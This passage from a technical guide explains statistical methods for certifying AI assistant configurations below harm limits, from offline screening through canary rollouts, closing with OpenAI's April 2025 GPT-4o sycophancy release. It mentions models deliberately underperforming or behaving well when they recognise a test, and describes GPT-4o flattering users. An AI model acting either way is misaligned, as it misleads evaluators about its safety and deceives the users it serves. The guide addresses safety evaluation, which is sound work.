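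The correction also means that some safe candidates will fail. With 1,000 conversations and the Bonferroni cut-off, a candidate passes only if at most 9 are harmful. A candidate with a true harm rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 46% chance of passing. With 2,000 conversations, the chance rises to about 89%. Offline conversations are fairly cheap, so running more of them is usually better than loosening the cut-off.

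### What the certified set guarantees

The certified set is C1, C2 and C3, which go on to live traffic. The guarantee is that if the team repeated the whole procedure many times on fresh test data, every candidate in the certified set would have a true harm rate of 2% or less in at least 95% of those repetitions.

The guarantee covers all the configurations in the set together, so it holds for whichever one the team later picks. The team can choose the most useful configuration or the cheapest, and can even use the same test data to decide, without weakening the guarantee. In the later stages, the team can therefore concentrate on usefulness.

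The guarantee doesn't cover a configuration that the team has edited since the test, because that is a new candidate. It also doesn't hold if the team keeps retesting C4 until it passes. A candidate that is just over the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single test with a 5% cut-off, and about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

An empty certified set is a legitimate result, and much of the protection from screening comes from the option to certify nothing. Farzaneh and Simeone compared 12 settings of a program that classifies pictures of clothes. They set a maximum error rate of 20% and accepted a 20% chance of exceeding it. Over 100 random splits of the data, choosing the setting with the lowest observed error exceeded the maximum 53% of the time, while learn-then-test exceeded it 3% of the time. When learn-then-test certified several settings, they also chose the one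 with the lowest observed error. Both methods would therefore have made the same choice whenever any setting passed, so the difference should come entirely from splits where learn-then-test certified nothing.

The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with the one split the paper reports in detail. On that split, four settings passed easily, with observed errors of about 16%. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on this experiment, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

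### Testing in a fixed order

If the team has a good idea of which candidates are safest, it can write down an order before the test, give each candidate the full 5% cut-off in turn, and stop at the first failure. No correction is necessary, because an error can occur only if the first unsafe candidate on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Suppose the team orders the candidates C3, C1, C2, C4, C5, C6. The first four all have p-values below 0.05, so the team certifies one more than Holm does. If it thinks web search is safer than the blunt prompt and puts C5 before C4, it stops at C5 and never considers C4. If it puts C5 first, it certifies nothing. Even with a bad order, the guarantee still limits the risk of certifying unsafe candidates.

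The order must not depend on the test data. C1 and C2 differ only in the amount of reasoning, and harm may not rise steadily with the reasoning budget, so a small pilot test on separate questions would be a better guide than assuming that less reasoning is safer.

### Several limits at once

The last section recommended one limit on grave harm and another on harm of any kind. To certify a candidate against both, the team calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one. If a candidate breaks either limit, the p-value for that limit is rarely small, so the larger of the two is rarely small either. The team therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of limits.

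But a candidate can now fail because of whichever limit is hardest to test. Suppose C1 had no grave harm in its 1,000 conversations. Its p-value against a limit of 0.05% would be 0.9995^1000, or 0.61, and that would become its overall p-value. C1 would fail because 1,000 conversations are too few to test that limit.

Testing a configuration against only one limit can leave the others violated. Farzaneh and Simeone tuned a scheduler for a wireless network with a separate delay limit for each of two classes of user. When they certified only the first class's delay, the second class's delay exceeded its limit in 83% of 100 runs, and when they certified only the second, the first exceeded its limit in 87%.

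When there are many candidates and several limits, *Pareto testing* can reduce the number of tests. The team splits its data in two. It uses the first half to discard any candidate that another one matches or beats on every measure, including usefulness, and to rank the rest from most to least likely to be safe. It then tests them in that order on the second half, so only half the data counts towards certification. With six candidates the team would probably lose more than it gained, but with a hundred candidate prompts it could gain a lot.

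### Allowing a few false certifications

A team with a long list of candidates may tolerate some errors and limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of unsafe candidates in the certified set. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to do this. With six candidates and a 5% limit, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/6, the second with 0.05 × 2/6 and so on. It then certifies every candidate up to the last one whose p-value is below its cut-off.

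This gains nothing in the running example, where the procedure certifies C1 to C3, as Holm does. The procedure's standard guarantee also assumes independent results, which the team won't have if all the candidates answer the same questions. A stricter version that allows any dependence would exclude C3 by a very small margin.

A more basic problem with controlling the false discovery rate is that the team will deploy only one or a few of the certified candidates, and it will choose the most useful. If one of 20 certified candidates is unsafe, only 5% of the set is unsafe, but the team may still deploy that one. For example, a prompt that encourages bold answers may be both the most useful and the one over the limit. Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for drawing up a shortlist that will go through another test, but the family-wise error rate is the better choice when certified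 candidates go directly to users.

Farzaneh and Simeone's prompt-selection experiment controlled the false discovery rate at 10%. A small language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, classified film reviews as positive or negative. A larger model in the same family wrote 100 candidate prompts, and a prompt was acceptable if the small model's error rate with it was at most 20%. The aim was to find the shortest acceptable prompt, since operators often pay by the length of the text. The experiment used 1,000 reviews to order the candidates, 1,000 to test them and another 1,000 to check the results.

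The experiment compared ordinary learn-then-test and Pareto testing with a third method that arranges the prompts in a branching graph. GPT-4 Turbo judged which prompt in each pair was more likely to produce correct answers, and the method combined these judgments with the data in the first set. Testing starts with the most promising prompts and moves along the branches. If a prompt fails, the method skips the prompts after it on that branch but continues along the others, whereas testing in a single fixed order would stop altogether.

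Over 100 random splits, the graph method consistently found shorter acceptable prompts than the other two methods, and all three kept the false discovery rate within 10%. Bad advice from GPT-4 Turbo could have made the search less efficient but couldn't have invalidated the guarantee. The experiment is encouraging for operators with many prompts to screen, but a 20% error rate in sorting film reviews is far easier to test than a 2% rate of harmful medical advice.

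### Stopping early with e-values

So far the team has had to run all 1,000 conversations for every candidate before looking at the results. It might want to abandon C6 after a few hundred, or certify C1 as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values don't allow this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking a p-value as data arrive is certain to see it fall below the cut-off eventually, even if the hypothesis is true.

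An e-value avoids the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 for each candidate and bets against the hypothesis that the candidate is over the limit. After each conversation it updates the stake:

new stake = old stake × (1 + b × (L − harm))

The harm is 1 if the conversation was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and b is the size of the bet. With b = 0.5 and a limit of 2%, a harmless conversation multiplies the stake by 1.01 and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.51. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 1.01 + 0.02 × 0.51, which is 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average.

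If the bets are fair or losing, the chance that the stake ever reaches 120 is at most 1 in 120, however long the betting goes on. This limit equals the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05 / 6, so the team can check the stake after every conversation and certify a candidate as soon as its stake reaches 120.

Suppose each candidate's harmful conversations are spread evenly through its 1,000. C1's stake would reach 120 after about 690 conversations, so the team could skip the other 310. C6 would have 10 harmful conversations in its first 400, and its stake would be about 0.06. Even if the remaining 600 were all harmless, the stake would reach only about 23, so the team could drop C6 at that point. Dropping a candidate never endangers the guarantee, because only a candidate that passes can be falsely certified.

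Being able to stop at any time makes the test less powerful. After 1,000 conversations, C2's stake would be 89 and C3's would be 23, so neither would pass, although both pass with Holm's procedure and exact p-values. A better choice of b would help C2 a little. Methods that adjust the bet according to earlier results choose b automatically, but they still lose some power.

The team can also choose which candidate to test next. In an experiment with 20 settings of the wireless scheduler, Farzaneh and Simeone compared random choice with a rule that selected the uncertified candidate with the largest stake in three-quarters of rounds. With the family-wise error rate controlled at 10%, the rule certified half as many acceptable settings in about 335 rounds as random choice did in 2,000.

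The team may choose which candidate gets the next conversation, but the conversation itself must still be a random draw from the test population. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who instead search for weak spots, using earlier answers to choose the next question. Their e-values can support a rigorous conclusion after as few as 20 observations, but only about whether a weak spot exists. Such an audit can't show that the average harm rate is below 2%, because it deliberately over-represents difficult cases. Passing the audit also proves little unless the auditor was good enough to find a weak spot if there was one.

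### Screening with an automatic judge

Screening six candidates on 1,000 conversations each requires 6,000 labels, and the p-values above assume every label is correct. If the team uses uncorrected labels from an automatic judge, it will certify the judged harm rate instead of the true one.

The team can use the correction from the last section in an e-value. For each conversation that a human labels, the team takes the judge's average over a batch of other conversations, adds the human's label, and subtracts the judge's label. The result is correct on average, so it can replace the harm in the betting formula. However, it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the team usually has to make smaller bets.

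Farzaneh and Simeone simulated this with 20 scheduler settings, 16 of which met a limit of 30%. With 80 true labels per setting, the corrected method certified 94% of the acceptable settings, while using true labels alone certified 59%. With 2,000 true labels, using them alone still certified less than 80%.

These results are probably too optimistic for a judge of medical advice. The simulated judge was a formula that moved each true label slightly towards the average and added a small constant error, so it never confused a bad outcome with a good one. A real judge makes different mistakes in different conversations, and each mistake makes the correction noisier. With a poor judge, the team could need more human labels than if it had ignored the judge. An adaptive version of the method reduces this risk by betting with several degrees of trust in the judge and giving more weight to the ones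 whose bets are winning.

### When harm is rare

A 2% limit is easy to test compared with the limits that make sense for grave harm. Suppose the team wants to show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and that its test finds no cases at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out p with 95% confidence, the team needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

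(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step uses the approximations that ln(0.05) is about −3 and that ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The result is known as the *rule of three*. After n clean trials, the team can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 / n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level, the team needs about 30,000 clean trials.

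The 30,000 trials are enough for one candidate with no harmful results. With six candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the 3 in the calculation becomes 4.8, and each candidate needs about 48,000 trials. A candidate tested alone would need about 47,000 if one trial produced a harmful result. Good candidates will also often fail. A configuration with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a harmful result.

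Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean prompts are needed to meet three different standards, using a harm rate of 1%. The first is a less than 5% chance of passing a model whose harm rate is 1%. This takes 299 prompts, consistent with the rule of three. The other two standards compare a harm rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. Halving the odds that the tested model has the higher rate takes 138 clean prompts, and dividing those odds by ten takes 458. AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for all three standards.

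Halving the odds is only a modest gain. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still see a one in three chance that the model has the higher rate. A clean result also quickly becomes weaker evidence as harm gets rarer. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which would lower an even chance to about 44%. One harmful answer among the 520 would instead multiply those odds by 1.54.

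Kaur also calculates a floor, the lowest rate of harm at which a test of a given size can provide even this much evidence. For a test of 100,000 prompts, the floor for halving the odds is about 1.4 in 100,000. By the same formula, the floor for dividing the odds by ten is about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that if the rate of a harm is below the floor, a larger set of prompts within a feasible budget won't provide enough evidence, and the operator needs another kind. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, because the true rates of catastrophic misuse are mostly unmeasured.

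A red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harmful output, may provide stronger evidence than ordinary prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. In Kaur's comparison, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to do the same at a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and an operator would have to estimate its own by running the same campaign against configurations it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

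All these sample sizes assume independent trials, which are difficult to produce in large numbers. A team might write 3,000 questions and ask a model to paraphrase each one ten times. If the paraphrases of a question always succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials count as only 3,000 independent ones, and finding no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Asking one question many times has the same problem. It shows how much the answers to that question vary, but not how the system handles questions the team didn't think of.

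### Test questions and real users

The most serious objection to offline screening is that its guarantee applies only to the population from which the test conversations came. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025), a review of these methods for wireless networks, similarly notes that guarantees an operator establishes before deployment can fail when live conditions differ from the test conditions, or when two AI systems that passed separate tests interfere with each other.

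A candidate that tests below the limit can exceed it in deployment if real users ask a different mix of questions. Suppose C2 misleads users in 5% of conversations about combining medicines and in 0.33% of all others. If 10% of the test conversations are about combining medicines, its overall rate is 0.8%, which is what the team observed. If 40% of real users' conversations are about this, the rate is 2.2%, and C2 would be over the limit even though every calculation was correct. A test can also omit a whole kind of harm, as OpenAI's offline evaluations did with sycophancy.

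A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and explains why more prompts may not help. If a model makes one decision to behave well during testing, all the results depend on that decision, so they are not independent. Suppose the team thinks an unsafe candidate would have a 10% chance of recognising the test and behaving perfectly throughout. An unsafe candidate would then produce a clean result at least 10% of the time, so a clean result could reduce the odds that the candidate is unsafe by at most a factor of ten, however many prompts the team used.

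The team can reduce both problems by drawing its test questions at random from recent conversations with C0, after removing personal details. The test will then have the same mix of topics as real use, and the same spelling mistakes and missing information. It should also be harder to recognise as a test. But a random sample contains few rare, dangerous situations. If 1% of users ask about overdoses, a sample of 1,000 will include about 10 such conversations. The team can include more of them and give each one less weight in the total, but it must then use a statistical test for bounded scores, because the exact binomial formula no longer applies.

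Sampling single questions also misses harm that develops during a conversation. The team can look for it by replaying whole conversations, sending each candidate the messages that users originally sent to C0. However, those messages may not fit once the candidate's answer differs from C0's. If C0 asked a user's age and C4 doesn't, the user's next message, "I'm 71", will make little sense to C4. The team can replay each conversation up to a point and score only the next reply, but this gives a harm rate per reply when the limit is per conversation. Alternatively, another model can play the user from that point on, although its messages may be less realistic and may make the test easier to detect.

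Replay is less informative for candidates that change what users do. For example, people who know the assistant can search the web may ask C5 for today's news about a drug recall, which they wouldn't have asked C0. Replaying old conversations can't test how C5 would handle that request.

The team can use C0, which has both offline and live results, to measure some of the remaining gap. Suppose C0's harm rate is 1% in the offline test and 1.6% in live use. If the candidates' rates rise by the same proportion, the team should lower its offline limit from 2% to 1.25%. Only C1 would meet that limit with the present data. The team would have to adjust the limit before looking at the candidates' results, and it still couldn't be sure that the proportion was the same for all of them. C6, for example, runs on a newer model, which may be better than C0's at recognising a test.

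## The first live traffic, and when to stop

C1, C2 and C3 have passed the offline gate, and the team now introduces them to live traffic in three steps. In shadow running, a candidate answers real requests but users see only C0's answers. In a canary, a small share of users get the candidate's answers. In a ramp, that share grows in planned stages. Suppose the health assistant has 20,000 conversations a day.

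### Shadow running

The team copies a sample of live requests, say 5% or 1,000 a day, to each candidate and stores the answers for scoring. Users don't see these answers, so they can't be misled by them, and the candidates are tested on the current mix of questions. This could expose the problem with C2 in the last section's example, where an offline test with too few questions about combining medicines gave a harm rate of 0.8% when the true rate was 2.2%.

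Shadow running also shows how a candidate performs under live conditions. C2 has four times C0's reasoning budget, so it might answer too slowly at the busiest hour or cost more than the team expected.

Because C0 and the candidate answer the same requests, the team can compare them directly. Suppose that out of 5,000 requests, C0 alone gives a seriously misleading answer to 35, and C2 alone to 20. If the two were equally likely to mislead, a split at least this favourable to C2 would happen about 3% of the time. Requests where both mislead, or neither does, don't help show which one misleads less often.

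Users reply to C0's answer, so the candidate's conversation diverges from the real one after one turn, as with replayed conversations. Shadow running therefore can't measure how many questions a candidate resolves or whether people act on its bad advice. A candidate with tools can also do real damage in shadow. It could cancel somebody's appointment, for example, so the team has to block or simulate any action with outside effects.

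### The canary and the ramp

A canary at 1% gives a candidate about 200 conversations a day. The team should randomize by user rather than by conversation. Each person then deals with one consistent assistant, and the team can trace a harm that builds up over several conversations to the right configuration.

Uber's staged rollout pairs each candidate group with a control group of the same size. Zhao and colleagues give an example with five one-day stages, in which the new feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users. On the first day, another 1% serve as the control group. The remaining 98% also get the old version, but the analysis excludes their data.

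Equal groups guard against Simpson's paradox, in which pooling the data reverses a comparison that holds on each day. If C1 had 1% of traffic on a quiet Monday and 50% on a Saturday full of urgent questions, its pooled harm rate would mostly reflect Saturday, while C0's would reflect both days. C1 could then look worse even if it did better on both days.

A canary can catch faults that depend on what users do. Feng and Zhao, data scientists on Uber's experimentation team, describe a feature that let people log in with a phone number. Uber released it in one city, where the share of sessions that included a trip fell. Before the feature reached the rest of the country, Uber found that many users who had it couldn't sign in.

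Rare harms are unlikely to show up in a small canary. If C3 did grave harm in 0.1% of conversations, three days at 1% of traffic would have only a 45% chance of including at least one case. Each stage of the ramp reveals rarer harms, but only by exposing more people to them. Some problems appear only at scale, such as when an assistant sends everyone in a town to the same small clinic.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

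The team wants to check the results every day, or every hour, and pull a candidate as soon as it looks harmful. With an ordinary test, this produces too many false alarms. Suppose C1 is exactly as harmful as C0, and the team runs a 5% test at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant difference. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the chance of a false alarm as 14.2%, rising to 37.4% with 100 looks and 53% with 1,000. Five tests on separate data would give 23%. The chance is lower here because each look includes the data from earlier looks, which makes the results correlated.

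Feng and Zhao saw the same effect at Uber. A standard t-test, checked continuously, gave false alarms 50% of the time. A sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, still gave them just over 30% of the time, because it treated every session as independent when sessions by the same user were highly correlated. A health assistant would have this problem too, since someone who asks ten questions about one drug may get ten bad answers for the same reason.

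Uber's correction splits the users in each group at random into, say, ten parts. The software calculates the average ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and estimates the variance from how much the results move:

variance = (R − 1) / R × sum over the R parts of (average without that part − overall average)²

All of a user's sessions fall in the same part, so users with many similar sessions make the ten averages vary more. With this correction, the false-alarm rate fell to 5%.

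A false alarm on harm makes the team drop a good candidate, or at least delays it. Repeatedly checking for improvement is more dangerous, because if the team expands a candidate's traffic the first time its harm rate looks significantly lower than C0's, it will sometimes promote a candidate whose low rate was due to chance.

### A sequential test for harm

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. It compares two exact possibilities. Here they are that the candidate's harm rate is 2%, the limit, and that it is 4%, a rate the team fears. After n scored conversations, k of them harmful, the team calculates how much more likely the results are at 4% than at 2%:

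ratio = (0.04 / 0.02)^k × (0.96 / 0.98)^(n − k)

Each harmful conversation doubles the ratio, and each harmless one lowers it by about 2%. The team sets the two boundaries based on the error rates it will tolerate. Suppose it tolerates a 5% chance of stopping a candidate with a 2% harm rate and a 5% chance of accepting one with a 4% harm rate. It then stops the candidate when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and accepts the 2% rate when the ratio falls to 1/19. Between these boundaries, it keeps collecting data.

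| Conversations scored | Stop the candidate if harmful conversations reach | Accept the 2% rate if harmful conversations are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | Not yet possible |
| 200 | 10 | 1 |
| 300 | 13 | 4 |
| 400 | 16 | 7 |

The average length of the test follows from the logarithm of the ratio. Each harmful conversation adds 0.693 to it and each harmless one subtracts 0.0206. For a 4% candidate, the average change per conversation is

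0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079

The test ends at +2.94, the logarithm of 19, in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average end point is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0079 gives about 330 conversations, about 13 of them harmful. The true average is closer to 360 because the last harmful conversation usually pushes the ratio slightly past the boundary, which this calculation ignores.

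Checking the results only once, at the end, would take roughly 800 conversations for the same error rates. *Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments* (2022) notes that no sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's when the choice is between two exactly specified hypotheses.

The length of the test depends on the true rate. A candidate with a 10% rate would last about 60 conversations, while one with a 2.9% rate, where the evidence favours neither 2% nor 4%, would take about 600. C2's rate of 2.2% is over the limit, but the test would stop it only about one time in ten, because 2.2% is much closer to 2% than to 4%. The team could lower the feared rate from 4% to 3%, but would then need many more conversations.

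It could also accept more false alarms. If it allowed a 20% chance of stopping a 2% candidate, it would stop a 4% candidate after about 170 conversations instead of 330. An operator with a satisfactory C0 might well prefer this.

The calculation assumes that the team knows which conversations were harmful. If the team instead relies on the automatic judge from the earlier example, the judge would flag 4.9% of conversations at the limit and 6.6% at the feared rate. These two rates are harder to tell apart than the true rates, so the average number of conversations rises from 330 to about 960, even if the team knows the judge's error rates exactly.

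### Fixed schedules and tests valid at any time

Drug trials usually plan a small number of looks at the data and require stronger evidence at each than a trial with a single look would. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists three sets of p-value cut-offs for five looks. Each set keeps the overall false-alarm rate at about 5%.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
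| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

The O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs lose little power at the final look, but they are so strict early on that stopping at the first look is almost impossible. Pocock's equal cut-offs suit a harm alarm better, because stopping early protects users. The O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs suit the decision to declare a candidate an improvement.

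These schedules work only if the team keeps to them. With an alpha-spending function, the team can instead look earlier or later than planned, because the function fixes how much of the 5% they may use by each point in the test. However, *Sequential Analysis* warns that the decision to look must not depend on the data. An engineer who opens the dashboard because complaints are rising breaks that condition. *Let Them Peek* (2026), which proposes scheduled looks for online experiments, argues that delegating the test to a software agent would keep its guarantees valid in practice.

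A test that is valid at any time doesn't need a fixed schedule for checking results. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) defines p-values that remain correct whenever the user decides to stop, so people can watch an ordinary dashboard continuously. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial Adobe service that does the same with confidence intervals. The e-values in the last section belong to the same family of methods.

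Uber's framework uses a version of Wald's test that averages over many possible differences between the candidate and the control group, instead of choosing one feared rate. It gives this interval for the difference:

observed difference ± √(V × (V + τ) / τ × (ln((V + τ) / V) − 2 × ln(α)))

V is the variance of the observed difference, α is the false-alarm rate, and τ sets how large a difference the team expects. Suppose C0 and C1 each have 5,000 conversations and harm rates near 1.5%, and the team expects differences of about one percentage point. The interval then extends 0.75 percentage points either side of the observed difference, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary interval, which is valid only if the team looks at the data once.

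*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) proves that a test with no end date can't keep the same p-value cut-off forever, though it can come arbitrarily close. For a one-week canary with a daily review, testing only at the scheduled reviews is more sensitive than continuous monitoring. An automatic shut-off has to run all the time, so the wider interval that comes with continuous monitoring is worth accepting there.

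### How large each stage should be

The cost of a stage depends on how many people it exposes before the team can react:

extra harm = conversations per day × candidate's share × extra harm rate × days until traffic is back on C0

Suppose C0's live harm rate is 1.6%, a candidate's is 4%, and the team takes two days to detect the problem and restore C0. The candidate causes about 10 extra harmful conversations at a 1% share of traffic and 480 at a 50% share. A team that can switch back within minutes can increase a candidate's share in larger steps than one that needs a day.

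But small stages take longer to reveal a problem. Using the sample-size formula that Zhao and colleagues give for their test, the team would need about 6,900 conversations in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 1.6% to 2.6%. That would take 35 days at a 1% share and less than two days at 20%, so a first week without an alarm in a 1% canary is weak evidence of safety.

The framework offers three ways to set the stages. A time-based ramp follows a timetable and continues unless there is an alarm. A power-based ramp uses traffic shares that will give the test enough data by a deadline. A risk-based ramp expands as fast as possible while keeping the chance that the total loss exceeds a given amount below a set level.

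Zhao and colleagues tried all three methods on a week of data from a feature that had caused no regression. For each method, they split the users at random 200 times and artificially changed the monitored measure in one group by 5% on average. The risk-based ramp was meant to exceed its loss limit in no more than 10% of runs.

| Ramp | Hours to detect the change | Hours to full release without the change | Runs over the loss limit |
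|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, fast | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based ramp was the fastest in both situations, but it exceeded the loss limit as often as the slow timetable did. On simulated data, the slow timetable exceeded the limit in 5% of runs and the risk-based ramp in 10%. So the risk-based ramp is faster, with a level of risk that the team chooses, but it isn't safer than a cautious timetable. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a timetable.

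### Ramping within a harm budget

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balance Risk and Reward*, spread one budget over the whole release. The budget is the total damage the operator will accept compared with leaving everyone on the old version. Before each stage, their algorithm finds the largest group it can expose without too great a chance of exhausting the budget. In a slightly simplified notation, the condition is

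(b − S − μ(m)) / σ(m) ≤ Φ⁻¹(Δ)

Here m is the number of people who get the new version in the next stage, and b is the budget, written as a negative number. S is the total outcome so far among people who had the new version. μ(m) is the predicted outcome of the next group, minus what everyone who has had the new version by the end of that stage would have produced with the old one, and σ(m) is the uncertainty in that prediction. The operator allows a chance Δ of exhausting the budget at this stage, and Φ⁻¹ converts Δ into a number of standard deviations.

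For harm, where larger numbers are worse, the condition becomes simpler:

predicted extra harm + z × its standard deviation ≤ budget

Suppose the team will accept 50 extra harmful conversations from C2, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding that over five stages. It can allow about 1.02% per stage, because 0.9898^5 is about 0.95, and z is then 2.32. It knows that C0's live rate is 1.6%. Before any live results, its best guess for C2 is also 1.6%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The predicted extra harm is zero, so only the uncertainty counts:

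2.32 × √(0.0001 × m² + 0.0315 × m) ≤ 50

The first term under the root reflects doubt about C2's true rate, and the second reflects chance variation between conversations. The largest solution is about 2,000 conversations, a tenth of one day's traffic.

If 24 of those 2,000 turn out to be harmful, C2 looks slightly better than C0, and the condition allows about 17,000 more. If 44 are harmful, it allows only about 2,000 more, because C2 has used part of the budget and will probably use more. The algorithm limits C2 to half of each stage's traffic, so with one-day stages C2 would get 10,000 conversations in the first case instead of 17,000.

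Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases under each of several conditions, with a 5% limit on the chance of exhausting the budget. For four kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no results and extreme values, between 1.2% and 1.5% of releases exhausted it. The simulated feature was probably harmful, although the paper calls it beneficial, because a feature as beneficial as the paper describes would almost never exhaust the budget.

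When the new version got worse at every stage, 18.3% of releases exhausted the budget. The algorithm predicts the next stage from the earlier ones, so it keeps underestimating a growing harm. An assistant's harm could grow this way if cautious users received it first, or if people came to trust it more over time. Reserving part of the budget for later stages would help only a little, and Li and colleagues recommend it mainly for features that will change during the release.

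The comparison with an actual LinkedIn release was more encouraging. When the algorithm held some budget back, it produced a schedule that roughly matched the six stages company data scientists had chosen by judgement, without a budget. The individual outcomes were private, so the test used simulated ones based on group averages.

More recent systems automate more of the release. *AgentX* (2026) describes software agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that propose, program and test changes to its recommendations. Each change first gets limited traffic for a minimum period, and monitoring can halt it before full release. Severe damage to a protected measure blocks a change, while moderate damage sends it to human reviewers, who may approve it if the benefit is large enough. Allowing such approvals may be reasonable for viewing time, but not for a safety limit. *Let Them Peek* still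 lists combining sequential boundaries with adaptive allocation as future work.

### Harm that appears late or goes unreported

All these methods assume that the team learns about harm before deciding on the next stage. Someone who stops taking a medicine on the assistant's advice may not become ill for two weeks. A ramp with five one-day stages would reach every user before the team heard of the first case.

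The simplest solution is to wait. If most harms appear within two weeks, the team can hold the candidate at 1% for two weeks after the canary has enough conversations. This delays a good candidate, but does little harm if C0 is adequate. Waiting at 50% would be much less useful, because half the users would already be at risk.

Waiting doesn't help when people never report the harm. Suppose only 5% of seriously misled users complain. A 2% harm rate then produces complaints in 0.1% of conversations, and a 4% rate in 0.2%. Wald's test on complaints would need about 6,900 conversations on average to stop the 4% candidate, and by then the candidate would have misled about 270 people. Scoring a random sample of conversations for harm is far faster. It also avoids a bias in complaints, because users may be less likely to complain about a confident, agreeable answer than a hesitant one, even when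 the confident answer is wrong.

Early proxies are signs that appear soon and predict the later harm. For the health assistant, a proxy could be a reply that tells someone to stop a prescribed drug without consulting a doctor, which the team can count the same day. The team should check on past data that the proxy predicts harm, and keep checking, since a new configuration can weaken the connection. For example, a candidate might stop giving that advice outright but start agreeing with users who suggest it themselves.

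Drug trials can use partial results from current patients, so that new patients can join before earlier ones have completed their follow-up. *TITE-STEIN* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses this time-to-event approach to extend a dose-finding design to late side effects and benefits. In simulations, it shortened trials and chose the best dose about as accurately as the version that waits for complete follow-up.

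A simple form of the idea weights each conversation by how much of its follow-up period has passed. Suppose the team follows each of C1's conversations for 28 days and has 400 with complete follow-up and 600 with only 7 days. So far, 8 of the 1,000 have led to harm. That gives a rate of 0.8%, which is too low because more harms may be on the way. If harm is equally likely on any day, the 600 recent conversations count as 150 complete ones, and the estimate becomes 8 / 550, or 1.5%. If only a tenth of harms appear in the first week, the recent conversations count as 60, and the estimate is 1.7%.

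The weights therefore depend on when harm tends to appear, which the team may not know for a new kind of configuration. Traffic also arrives much faster than patients do. After a jump from 1% to 50%, nearly all of C1's conversations would be less than a day old, and weighting couldn't make up for the missing follow-up.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, after putting it through most of the checks that this section and the last one describe. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment, in the longer account it published on 2 May, was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes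 the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Each check measured something other than the harm that occurred:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and answers in high-stakes situations such as suicide or health | No block on release |
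| Small A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it slightly off |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and company researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work had become part of the release process. The hands-on testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the positive numbers and the testers' impressions, and it shipped the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

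The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The emergency prompt was a sensible stopgap, but it also created a new configuration that OpenAI had very little time to test before releasing it to users.

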